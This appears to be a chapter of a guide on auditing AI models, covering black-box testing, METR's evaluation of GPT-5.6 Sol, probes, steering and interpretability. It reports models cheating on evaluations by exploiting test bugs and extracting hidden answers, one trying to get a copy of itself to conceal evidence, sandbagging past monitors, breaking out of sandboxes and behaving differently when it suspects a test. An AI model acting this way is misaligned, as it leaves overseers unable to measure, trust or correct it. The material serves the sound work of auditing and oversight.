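Random sampling is very unlikely to find a rare trigger. Suppose a model writes sabotaged code whenever a prompt contains the name of one software project, and that name appears in one request in 10 million. A thousand random prompts would have a one-in-10,000 chance of including it, and an auditor would need about seven million for an even chance. The 0.3% bound would still be true, since the average failure rate is tiny, but anyone who knew the name could set off the sabotage every time. An auditor can try likely triggers, such as dates, company names and unusual languages, but not every possible phrase.

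### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

An auditor can have good black-box access and still fail to get a usable number. In June, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up the software that runs the model as a coding agent. It also supplied updated answers to METR's questionnaire about risks inside the company.

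METR wanted to measure GPT-5.6's time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test uses coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, and that the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A common way to estimate it is to fit the curve 1/(1 + (t/h)^b) to the model's results, where t is the time a person needs, b is how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and h is the horizon. At t = h, the formula gives 50%. For a strong model, the longest tasks have a large influence on h.

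GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tests more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that set out the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs.

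| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's skill, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The raw reasoning and the railfree version could not resolve this, because neither could show what the model would have achieved without cheating.

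METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The judgement seems reasonable, but it is weaker than a measurement, and part of the evidence came from the company under review.

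METR had seen the model cheat, and OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that these faults were so visible, since a company that can catch them would probably catch worse ones too. It would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, because training might have taught that model to evade detection. METR considers this impossible to check in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, since it requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

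The terms of the evaluation also limit how much readers can rely on it. METR takes no payment for such evaluations and says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review. But OpenAI had to approve the post, and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

An auditor in the same position should close the loopholes and run the affected tasks again, with the scoring code on a machine the model can't reach. The auditor should also try rewording the instructions, because METR believes the wording affects how often models cheat. Testing stronger models also requires longer tasks. METR added longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But *AI R&D-relevant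 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own account of that update, reports that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

### When the model's behaviour spoils the test

Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol also cheat. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI ran an automated monitor over records of its hacking tests and found that every model it examined had tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear link to ability. One model, given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often had not mentioned it in their reasoning. AISI therefore combines the monitor with human review of transcripts and treats the monitor's count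 as a lower bound.

Sandbagging biases the result in the opposite direction, because the model does worse than it can. One sign is an odd pattern of scores, such as failing easy tasks while passing harder ones, or doing badly on a dangerous task but well on a harmless one that needs the same skills. To test for sandbagging, an auditor can build matched pairs of dangerous and harmless tasks, vary the consequences of a high score described in the prompt, and fine-tune the model if the developer allows it. Reading the model's reasoning won't always reveal sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model did so without alerting monitors built specifically to catch sandbagging. This shows that Astra can sandbag when told to, but not that it tends to do so.

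Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for because it can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks it is being watched, or badly because it thinks the situation isn't real. AISI could not tell how far Astra attacked outside targets because it believed they were simulated. The usual sign of evaluation awareness is a remark in the model's reasoning that it may be in a test. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its short test were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

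Auditors can make a model less likely to recognise a test by building tests from real records and removing clues. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, well below Apollo's figures, though the rate in the original traffic was only 0.76%. Clues are easy to overlook: when AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed environment, the agent worked out the institute's name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures. Auditors should also report results separately for runs with and without signs of awareness. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had shown such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This check misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down, but auditors with access to activations can look for it there.

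A test is contaminated if the model saw its questions or answers in training or can look them up during the run. Signs of contamination include much better results on old public questions than on new ones of similar difficulty, and correct answers with no sign of the work. Auditors can guard against this by writing new questions, keeping them from the developer, changing the details of familiar ones, and searching the transcripts for lookups. OpenAI built one of its tests after Astra had finished training. The test placed a model in a task just after a safety check had blocked one of the model's actions. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. The timing rules out memorised answers, but Astra may still have trained on similar situations.

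### When the auditor runs out of time

Too little time makes the other problems worse. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five business days with Astra before the model's release and got four. It had already narrowed its assessment. According to AEF-1, the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, independent evaluators often need at least 20 business days. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, ran five tasks and called its evaluation preliminary.

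The signs of a rushed audit are a shrinking scope, few repeat runs and no time to investigate failures. Auditors can prepare by building and checking their tests on older models before the new one arrives. During testing, they can stop repeating tasks whose results are already precise and spend the time on the uncertain ones. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that does this automatically. If there still isn't enough time, the auditor should narrow the conclusion to match the work done and publish how many days the audit had.

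### Where black-box testing is strong

Black-box tests cover the model, system prompt and filters together, as customers use them. An auditor with only the weights could miss that somebody forgot to switch on a filter. The tests also cost less than work on a model's internals, at least for short questions, and the developer does not have to hand over the weights, its most valuable secret.

Black-box tests are also easy to repeat. Gray Swan could try the same 1,810 attacks on Astra and on its predecessor, and OpenAI runs old jailbreaks against new models to check that they no longer work. Anyone with an account can test a public model without asking the developer. Of the 15 model evaluation reports that METR lists, three had no company involvement, all on models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families. If a developer disputes a finding about a public product, another auditor can send the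 same prompts and compare the responses, as long as that version is still running.

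## Auditing a model by examining and altering its internals

An auditor who sees only a model's answers has almost no chance of finding a trigger that appears once in 10 million requests, and cannot detect a suspicion the model never states. An auditor with access to the internals can look for both. These methods are newer than black-box tests and their results are harder to interpret, but auditors may have to rely on them more. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's researchers increasingly worry that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

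Most of these methods work on a token's vector, which each layer adds to before passing it on. In the formulas below, h is this vector at the layer the auditor chooses. In a large model, h has thousands of entries.

### Fine-tuning to bring out suppressed abilities

Fine-tuning can bring back a skill that safety training has suppressed. It can also test "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous material. The auditor trains the model briefly on worked examples and then tests it on different tasks.

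Grey-box access is enough to fine-tune a model, but an auditor who has the weights can try more settings and inspect what changed. The training can take little compute. One common technique, LoRA, leaves each large grid of weights W as it is and trains a small correction BA, so that the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, they hold 65,536 weights together, or 0.4% as many. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive such changes, names LoRA as one reason that safeguards have become easier to remove.

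Suppose a model solves 4% of a set of hacking tasks, and 45% after training on a hundred solved tasks from another set. Either the model already had the skill or the examples taught it. The auditor can test this by giving the same training to a weaker model that lacks the skill. If the weaker model reaches only 6%, the examples alone probably did not teach much. The distinction matters less if the auditor is worried about stolen weights, because a thief could get the skill with a short training run in either case.

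If the score stays at 4%, the auditor knows only that this much training on these examples did not bring out the skill. The examples may have been poor, since a model that imitates weak solutions will produce weak solutions, or too much training may have damaged the model's general ability. A model that no longer refuses but has lost general ability will get a falsely reassuring score on dangerous tasks, so *TamperBench* measures a tampered model's general ability as well as its willingness to comply with harmful requests. The auditor should report how many examples and training runs a negative result is based on.

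Auditors have particular reason to doubt low scores after unlearning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models whose makers had tried to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of a hazardous-knowledge benchmark. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, in some cases through a mechanism that resembles a backdoor.

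### Searching for failures with gradients

A red-teamer who tries prompts by hand learns little from a refusal except that the prompt failed. With access to gradients, an auditor can use software to search systematically even while the model is still refusing. The software uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tries them on the model, keeps the best and repeats. It replaces whole tokens because a prompt cannot be adjusted in tiny steps the way weights are during training. The prompts it finds are often near-nonsense that a person would be unlikely to think of.

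The auditor can also leave the prompt unchanged and search for the vector δ that makes the bad answer most likely when added to the activations h. The length of δ must stay below a limit ε. Activations can take any value, so this search is usually easier than one over whole words. Both kinds of search require white-box access.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues (2025) studied what auditors can learn from altering a model's weights or activations. They tested current methods of unlearning and safety fine-tuning against these "tampering" attacks and against attacks through the prompt. Tampering is an obvious test for a model whose weights are public or might leak, but the results also matter for models that people can reach only through a prompt. The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of prompt attacks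 that the researchers had held out, so an auditor might use tampering to estimate how a model would fare against prompts that nobody has invented yet.

Che and colleagues also found that models' resilience to many different attacks is "low-dimensional", meaning that a few underlying scores account for much of the variation. If that holds for the model under audit, a few well-chosen attacks can replace a longer list. But a correlation across many models is less reliable for predicting the resilience of any one model, and only some of the tampering attacks showed this correlation.

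A prompt that makes the model fail is about the clearest result an auditor can get, because anyone with the same version of the model can try it. A failure that appears only after adding a change δ to the activations h is harder to interpret, since there may be no text that would put the model in that state. With a large enough δ, an auditor can also force almost any model to produce almost any words. One safeguard is to search only for a δ that produces the opening of a helpful answer, then have an expert judge the rest, which the model has to supply. The auditor should also report the size of δ relative to h.

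A search that finds no failures may have got stuck. Some defences flatten the gradient that guides the search without removing the failure. To check for this, auditors can start the search from several different points, and can also run it on a model in which they have planted a weakness. If the search misses the planted weakness, then finding nothing in the real model is little evidence that the model has no weaknesses.

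### Probes

A probe is the simplest tool for reading activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with an imaginary three-neuron model. A researcher runs many texts about cats through the model and averages the activations to get (0.8, 0, 0.35). This average defines a direction in the model's activation space, and new activations that point the same way probably have something to do with cats.

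A linear probe computes **score = w·h + b**, where h is the vector of activations, w is the direction and b sets the threshold. The product w·h means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. If w = (0.8, 0, 0.35) and b = −0.4, then h = (0.7, 0.2, 0.4) gives a score of 0.56 + 0 + 0.14 − 0.4 = 0.30, which is above zero, so the probe raises an alarm. For h = (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), the score is −0.25 and it doesn't. In practice, the auditor gives a program activations from two labelled groups, such as lies and honest replies, and the program finds the w and b that best separate them.

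A probe needs only grey-box access to the activations and adds almost no computation to running the model. Getting suitable labelled examples is harder. If the auditor produced the lies by telling the model to lie, the probe may have learned to detect that instruction. If most of the lies were about money, it may have learned to detect that topic. An alarm means only that the activations resemble those from the training lies. To find out what the probe has learned, the auditor should test it on honest discussions of lying, fiction with dishonest characters, and honest mistakes. It is also worth training an ordinary classifier on the text alone, since the auditor does not need the activations if that classifier does equally well.

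A low score does not prove honesty either. The auditor may have chosen the wrong layer, or lies may differ from honest replies in a way that no single direction captures. Probes can fail on kinds of lie that were missing from their training examples. The auditor should also find out whether the developer has used the probe's scores to train the model, because such training could make the model honest or teach it to lie with activations that the probe does not detect.

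### How far to trust an alarm

Even a good probe raises mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies, and 1 reply in 1,000 is a lie. In a million replies, the counts would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest replies | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All replies | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

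Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are for lies, so about 9% of them are correct. In general, the probability that an alarm is correct is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of replies that are lies, s is the share of lies the probe catches, and f is the share of honest replies it flags.

Developers and researchers often test a probe on a set in which half the replies are lies. On such a set, 99% of this probe's alarms would be correct. The probe and its AUROC (the chance that it scores a random lie higher than a random honest reply) are the same in both cases. An auditor who reads that a probe is "99% precise" therefore needs to know how common lies were in the test.

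Cutting false alarms helps more than catching the last few lies. If f fell from 1% to 0.1% and s stayed the same, about 49% of alarms would be correct. A second check can have a similar effect. If another detector with the same error rates checked the flagged replies, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 90% of the replies that both flagged would be lies. Two probes trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes, so a person or a different method is a better second check.

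The first probe is still useful for deciding which replies to examine, since it narrows a million replies to about 11,000 and misses only 50 lies. It is much worse at measuring how often the model lies. A perfectly honest model would set off 10,000 alarms in a million replies, compared with 10,940 for the model in the table. If the false-alarm rate were actually 1.1% rather than 1%, the honest model would set off 11,000 alarms and appear to lie more often than the model in the table.

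### Sparse autoencoders and other maps of features

An auditor needs to know what to look for before training a probe, but other methods list what a model represents without that knowledge. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron, the unit inside a layer, is not a natural unit for human understanding, although it is the obvious place to start. Many neurons seemed "polysemantic", meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons and reuses the same neurons for other concepts.

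A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to undo this mixing. It turns h into a much longer list of features, f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then approximates h from these features as ĥ = W_d f + b_d. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣf_i. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many features active at once, and λ sets the balance. If training works, each text activates only a few of perhaps tens of thousands of features. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature.

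The auditor needs activations from a very large number of texts and the ability to switch features off to test their effect. If a feature labelled "hidden goal" becomes active just before a model inserts a flaw into a program, the auditor has a lead. If switching that feature off stops the flaws, and switching off other features of similar strength does not, the auditor has reasonable evidence that the feature is a cause of the flaws. If no worrying feature appears, the concept may have been missing from the training texts, or it may be in the part of h that the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

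The names researchers give to features often overstate how closely the features match a concept. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers believed meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and using the maps for tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods. An autoencoder can also score reasonably well on standard quality measures even when it has not captured what the model learned. Auditors should therefore run the same tool on a copy of the network with random weights, and distrust any measure that gives similar scores for both networks.

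Large developers have lowered their ambitions accordingly. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change during 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand a network's mechanisms, and now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

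### Whether single neurons are readable after all

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained.

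According to Cammarata, neurons extend their meanings as they learn, as a branch grows side branches. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an early image model, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

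In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI judged only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is about four percentage points, too small to explain the change, but a change of standard might explain part of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, praises the work but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata says the figure depends on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

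*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tested neurons in a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations under study on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so its performance seems to depend mostly on whichever neurons are strongly active. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

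These are better tests than asking whether a description sounds right, but both figures can mislead an auditor about rare behaviour. A 2.9% average rise in loss could include a large change on a few unusual inputs, the kind a backdoor would use. The 95% figure has the same problem as the lie detector. If it applies equally to passages that activate a neuron and passages that don't, and the neuron is active in 1 passage in 1,000, only about 2% of the passages the description picks out would activate it.

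Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. A neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to h, so its contribution can be translated into the words it makes more likely. One neuron in a Llama model makes "John" more likely both when the name belongs to John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it belongs to the Gospel writer. The neuron's inputs look unrelated, and an automated description of them did not mention the name, but its effect on the output is obvious. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron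 Basis*, had already found that describing a model's computation in terms of neurons is as sparse as using sparse autoencoders, and requires no second network to be trained.

Other results seem to point the other way. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to split a neuron's activity into distinct meanings, and one version of the method found about five per neuron in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the disagreement is about how to count, because Cammarata would treat several related meanings as one job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata counts too loosely. In IBTimes UK, Nanda calls the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and says several of its examples still look polysemantic. Tigges and colleagues themselves accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

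Nanda's other objection, which matters more for audits, is that a danger could come from a combination of neurons even if each one had a clear meaning. As Hindustan Times relates it, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which makes about 47 billion pairs, before counting larger groups. The unexplained remainder is also large in absolute terms. In a model with a million neurons, each with two poles, 2% is 40,000 poles. Auditors most need to examine the models whose designs are secret. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading developers knows whether the techniques work on those models, though some of the work probably carries over.

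The practical results so far are useful but modest. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text without using any training examples. These neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were more promising for finding behaviour introduced by fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original to look for the ones behind the new behaviour, including planted backdoors. An auditor might find a rare trigger this way without having to guess it. The method requires the weights from before and after fine-tuning, which is another reason to ask for checkpoints. Backdoors that researchers planted for an experiment may also be easier to find than ones that arose by themselves.

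Auditors can therefore get useful ideas about what a model is doing by examining its neurons, and can confirm or refute those ideas with experiments. These methods do not yet support a claim that a model contains nothing dangerous.

### Steering

In steering, the auditor adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs: h′ = h + αv. The vector v represents a concept, and α sets how strongly to push the activations toward it, or away from it if α is negative. Changing activations mid-computation normally requires white-box access, although a developer could let auditors do this through a limited service.

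Steering is one of the few ways to test whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. The auditor records the model's activations as it processes transcripts that look like tests and records of ordinary use. Subtracting the average activation for ordinary use from the average for tests gives the steering vector v. The auditor then reruns the safety tests with a negative coefficient α, which should make the model less likely to treat them as tests.

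If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs normally and in 8% with steering, the auditor should try steering with random vectors of the same length before attributing the increase to reduced suspicion. If those also produce 8%, steering is probably just making the model malfunction. Test scenarios also tend to contain more harmful requests than ordinary use does, so v may partly represent the model's recognition that a request is harmful. Steering away from v could then make the model less careful about harm, whether or not it suspects a test. The auditor can reduce this problem by matching the two sets of transcripts for subject and harmfulness.

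Unchanged behaviour after steering is reassuring only if the steering made the model less suspicious that it was being tested. The auditor can check whether the model makes fewer remarks about being tested, and whether a probe for evaluation awareness, trained on separate examples, gives lower scores. If both fall substantially and the model still behaves well, the original result deserves more trust. If neither changes, the auditor has learned nothing about how suspicion affects the model's behaviour.

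Steering with a fixed vector also assumes that the model represents the concept along a straight line. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes a network that instead represents a car's position on a hill along a curve. Moving the activations in a straight line from one position to another garbled the network's output at some points along the way. Some lines crossed the activations for a third position, and the car jumped there. If a concept such as truthfulness is similarly curved, steering may have no effect or may make the model incoherent. Auditors should therefore try several steering strengths (α) and check at each one that the model can still do ordinary tasks.

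A feature that describes the input well may also have little influence on what the model does next. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that the output vectors of single neurons steer about as well as trained vectors, which could spare auditors from collecting two sets of transcripts.

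### How developers have used these methods in system cards

Anthropic applied steering to this problem in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing internal patterns linked to recognising a test and rerunning some of the behavioural tests. One of these changes led to more misaligned behaviour, apparently in part because it made the model less aware of being tested. Some other changes made the model mention tests less often but had no notable effect on its behaviour. The result qualified Sonnet 4.5's good scores but did not overturn them, since some of the good behaviour may have depended on the model suspecting it was being tested.

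The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, estimates how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the model's belief that it is being tested to a concrete choice it makes. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

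A transcript in which the model privately suspected a test but acted no differently would score below 6, so the share of transcripts with some suspicion could be higher than 43%. The scores also depend on the judge interpreting the readouts correctly. cheema mainly complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or even of whether it made the model behave better or worse.

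Suppose, for illustration, that Mythos 5.2 misbehaved in 2% of all transcripts and never in the 43% where awareness shaped a choice. The rate in the remaining 57% would be 2% ÷ 0.57, or about 3.5%. That still wouldn't reliably estimate the rate in ordinary use, because the scenarios that triggered awareness may also have been the ones most likely to prompt misbehaviour.

The 43% figure is relevant to one of the card's most encouraging results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that the model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos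 5. The rate might have fallen because the newest model had learned to behave better, or because it had learned to recognise the test.

Comparing two other models suggests that evaluation awareness is not the whole explanation. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores, 36% and 35%, but Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios. But the awareness scores come from a different set of tests, so this comparison can't settle the question. Rerunning the sandbox scenarios while steering the models to suppress evaluation awareness would be a more direct check.

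Anthropic says that the rise in suspicion makes it harder to predict how the new models will behave in real settings. According to Help Net Security, the company uses interpretability alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. It still rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Behaviour has affected that rating more visibly than internal readings have. In its September system card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how its models had acted in cybersecurity evaluations.

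Investigators used internal methods afterwards to help explain those incidents. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has helped investigate them, including the one in which Claude models acted on the live internet during AISI's hacking tests. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which details of the situation drove its decision. An investigator who already has a suspicious transcript can compare specific explanations and test each one by changing the activations, while an auditor examining a model before release has to look for problems without knowing where they are.

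## How much access to internals improves audit results

Probes, steering and gradient searches can find things that prompts miss, but that doesn't show how often they lead an auditor to a better verdict. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that access to internals makes a large difference. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading models had only black-box access and a few documents. Researchers have since tested the claim on models whose faults they already knew, and found that the benefit depends heavily on what the auditor is looking for.

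### The argument against relying on black-box access

Black-box tests can prove that a failure exists but not that it is absent. Casper and colleagues think access to the internals can supply evidence of absence. Their example is a model that may pander to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect answers and look for pandering, but an auditor with access to the internals can check whether any classifier can tell from the activations if the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If none can, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. The logic is reasonable, but the test will seldom give such a clear result, because a capable model very likely does represent a user's stated politics. The auditor then still has to find out what the model does with that information.

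Internal access also strengthens attacks, including attacks on models that outsiders cannot open. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began on openly available models. Researchers used an open model's gradients to build a prompt, then tried it on the closed model. Black-box auditors also have difficulty explaining a model's decisions, because language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning. Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box audits are better at finding problems, even in a system that customers will only use as a black box.

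Casper and colleagues' evidence is mostly a survey of techniques. It shows that more access makes more tests possible, but it includes no trial in which two teams audited the same model with different levels of access. Some of the clearest examples come from image models, where software can use the gradient to adjust every pixel. For language models, they acknowledge that some black-box attacks are competitive with white-box ones.

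*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access. Such access gives concrete evidence about the system under audit, works for any system design, and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper's view that black-box access is not enough, since Cen and Alur leave open when an auditor needs more.

### Trading access against queries and computing power

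Cen returned to that question in November 2026 with Salil Goyal and Daniel Ho. They simulated an auditor with a small neural network, trained to reach a verdict from whatever information it received. They varied how far into the audited model the auditor could look, how many queries it could make, and how large its own network was. They ran each combination 64 times, with different random starting points and data, on three audit tasks.

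For the fairness task, they trained 1,650 small classifiers that gave yes-or-no predictions about members of two groups. The auditor had to estimate the gap between the groups' average predictions:

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

Deeper access reduced the average error of this estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger auditor network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the network was large enough to use them.

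An auditor can measure the gap between two groups in how often a model outputs "yes" from the outputs alone, and so mainly needs more of them. Suppose the model outputs "yes" for about half of each group. With 50 queries per group, the standard error of the measured gap is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, which could hide a serious disparity. With 5,000 queries per group, it is 0.01.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) changes a language model's activations and measures how its predictions respond. This method often found substantial bias where an ordinary black-box test found little. That seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues' result, but they estimated an average over a fixed population of inputs, whereas steering can expose a dependence that the chosen inputs never trigger. A different black-box test then confirmed the bias, so better prompts might also have found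 it.

Internals mattered much more for detecting falsified responses, where a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute so that the answer changed but the model's confidence stayed similar. An auditor who received only the yes-or-no answer scored an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance, however many queries or parameters it had. It could not have known that "no" was the wrong answer without already knowing the model.

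Adding the logit raised the average AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, plausibly because it is closest to the input and retains more information about it. These gains brought the average to about 0.69, well above chance but still poor. Increasing the number of queries beyond about 100 per model improved results little.

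The simulated auditor judged one response at a time. A real one could ask the same question from a second account, or send several nearly identical queries and look for inconsistent answers, so black-box auditors may do better than 0.50. White-box auditors may also do much better than 0.69, because anyone who holds the weights can run the query and compare the answers without training a detector. This only works if the weights are from the version the developer is running.

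### Detecting lies with and without activations

The third task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues took conversations in which a system prompt had told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and trained the auditor to pick out the lies. The auditor received the question and the reply but not the system prompt. Its average scores without hidden layers and with one were:

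| AUROC | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer therefore did slightly better than one given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. The layer closest to the output helped most, and each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less to the score. With only the reply text, the auditor scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, unlike on the other models, layers further from the output continued to help, and extra transcripts could make up for missing layers.

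The comparison probably overstates the benefit of access to activations. The auditor without them received little more than counts of the words in the question and reply, so it lost the word order. A capable language model reading the whole conversation would be a stronger baseline. *Benchmarking deception probes via black-to-white performance boosts*, by Avi Parrack, Carlo Leonardo Attubato and Stefan Heimersheim, examines the benefit more directly. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary of that paper, white-box probes outperformed black-box detectors only weakly.

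The scores also fell sharply on new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind used in training and 0.67 on others. On one kind, where a model changes its usual answer under pressure over possible harm, the detectors for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance.

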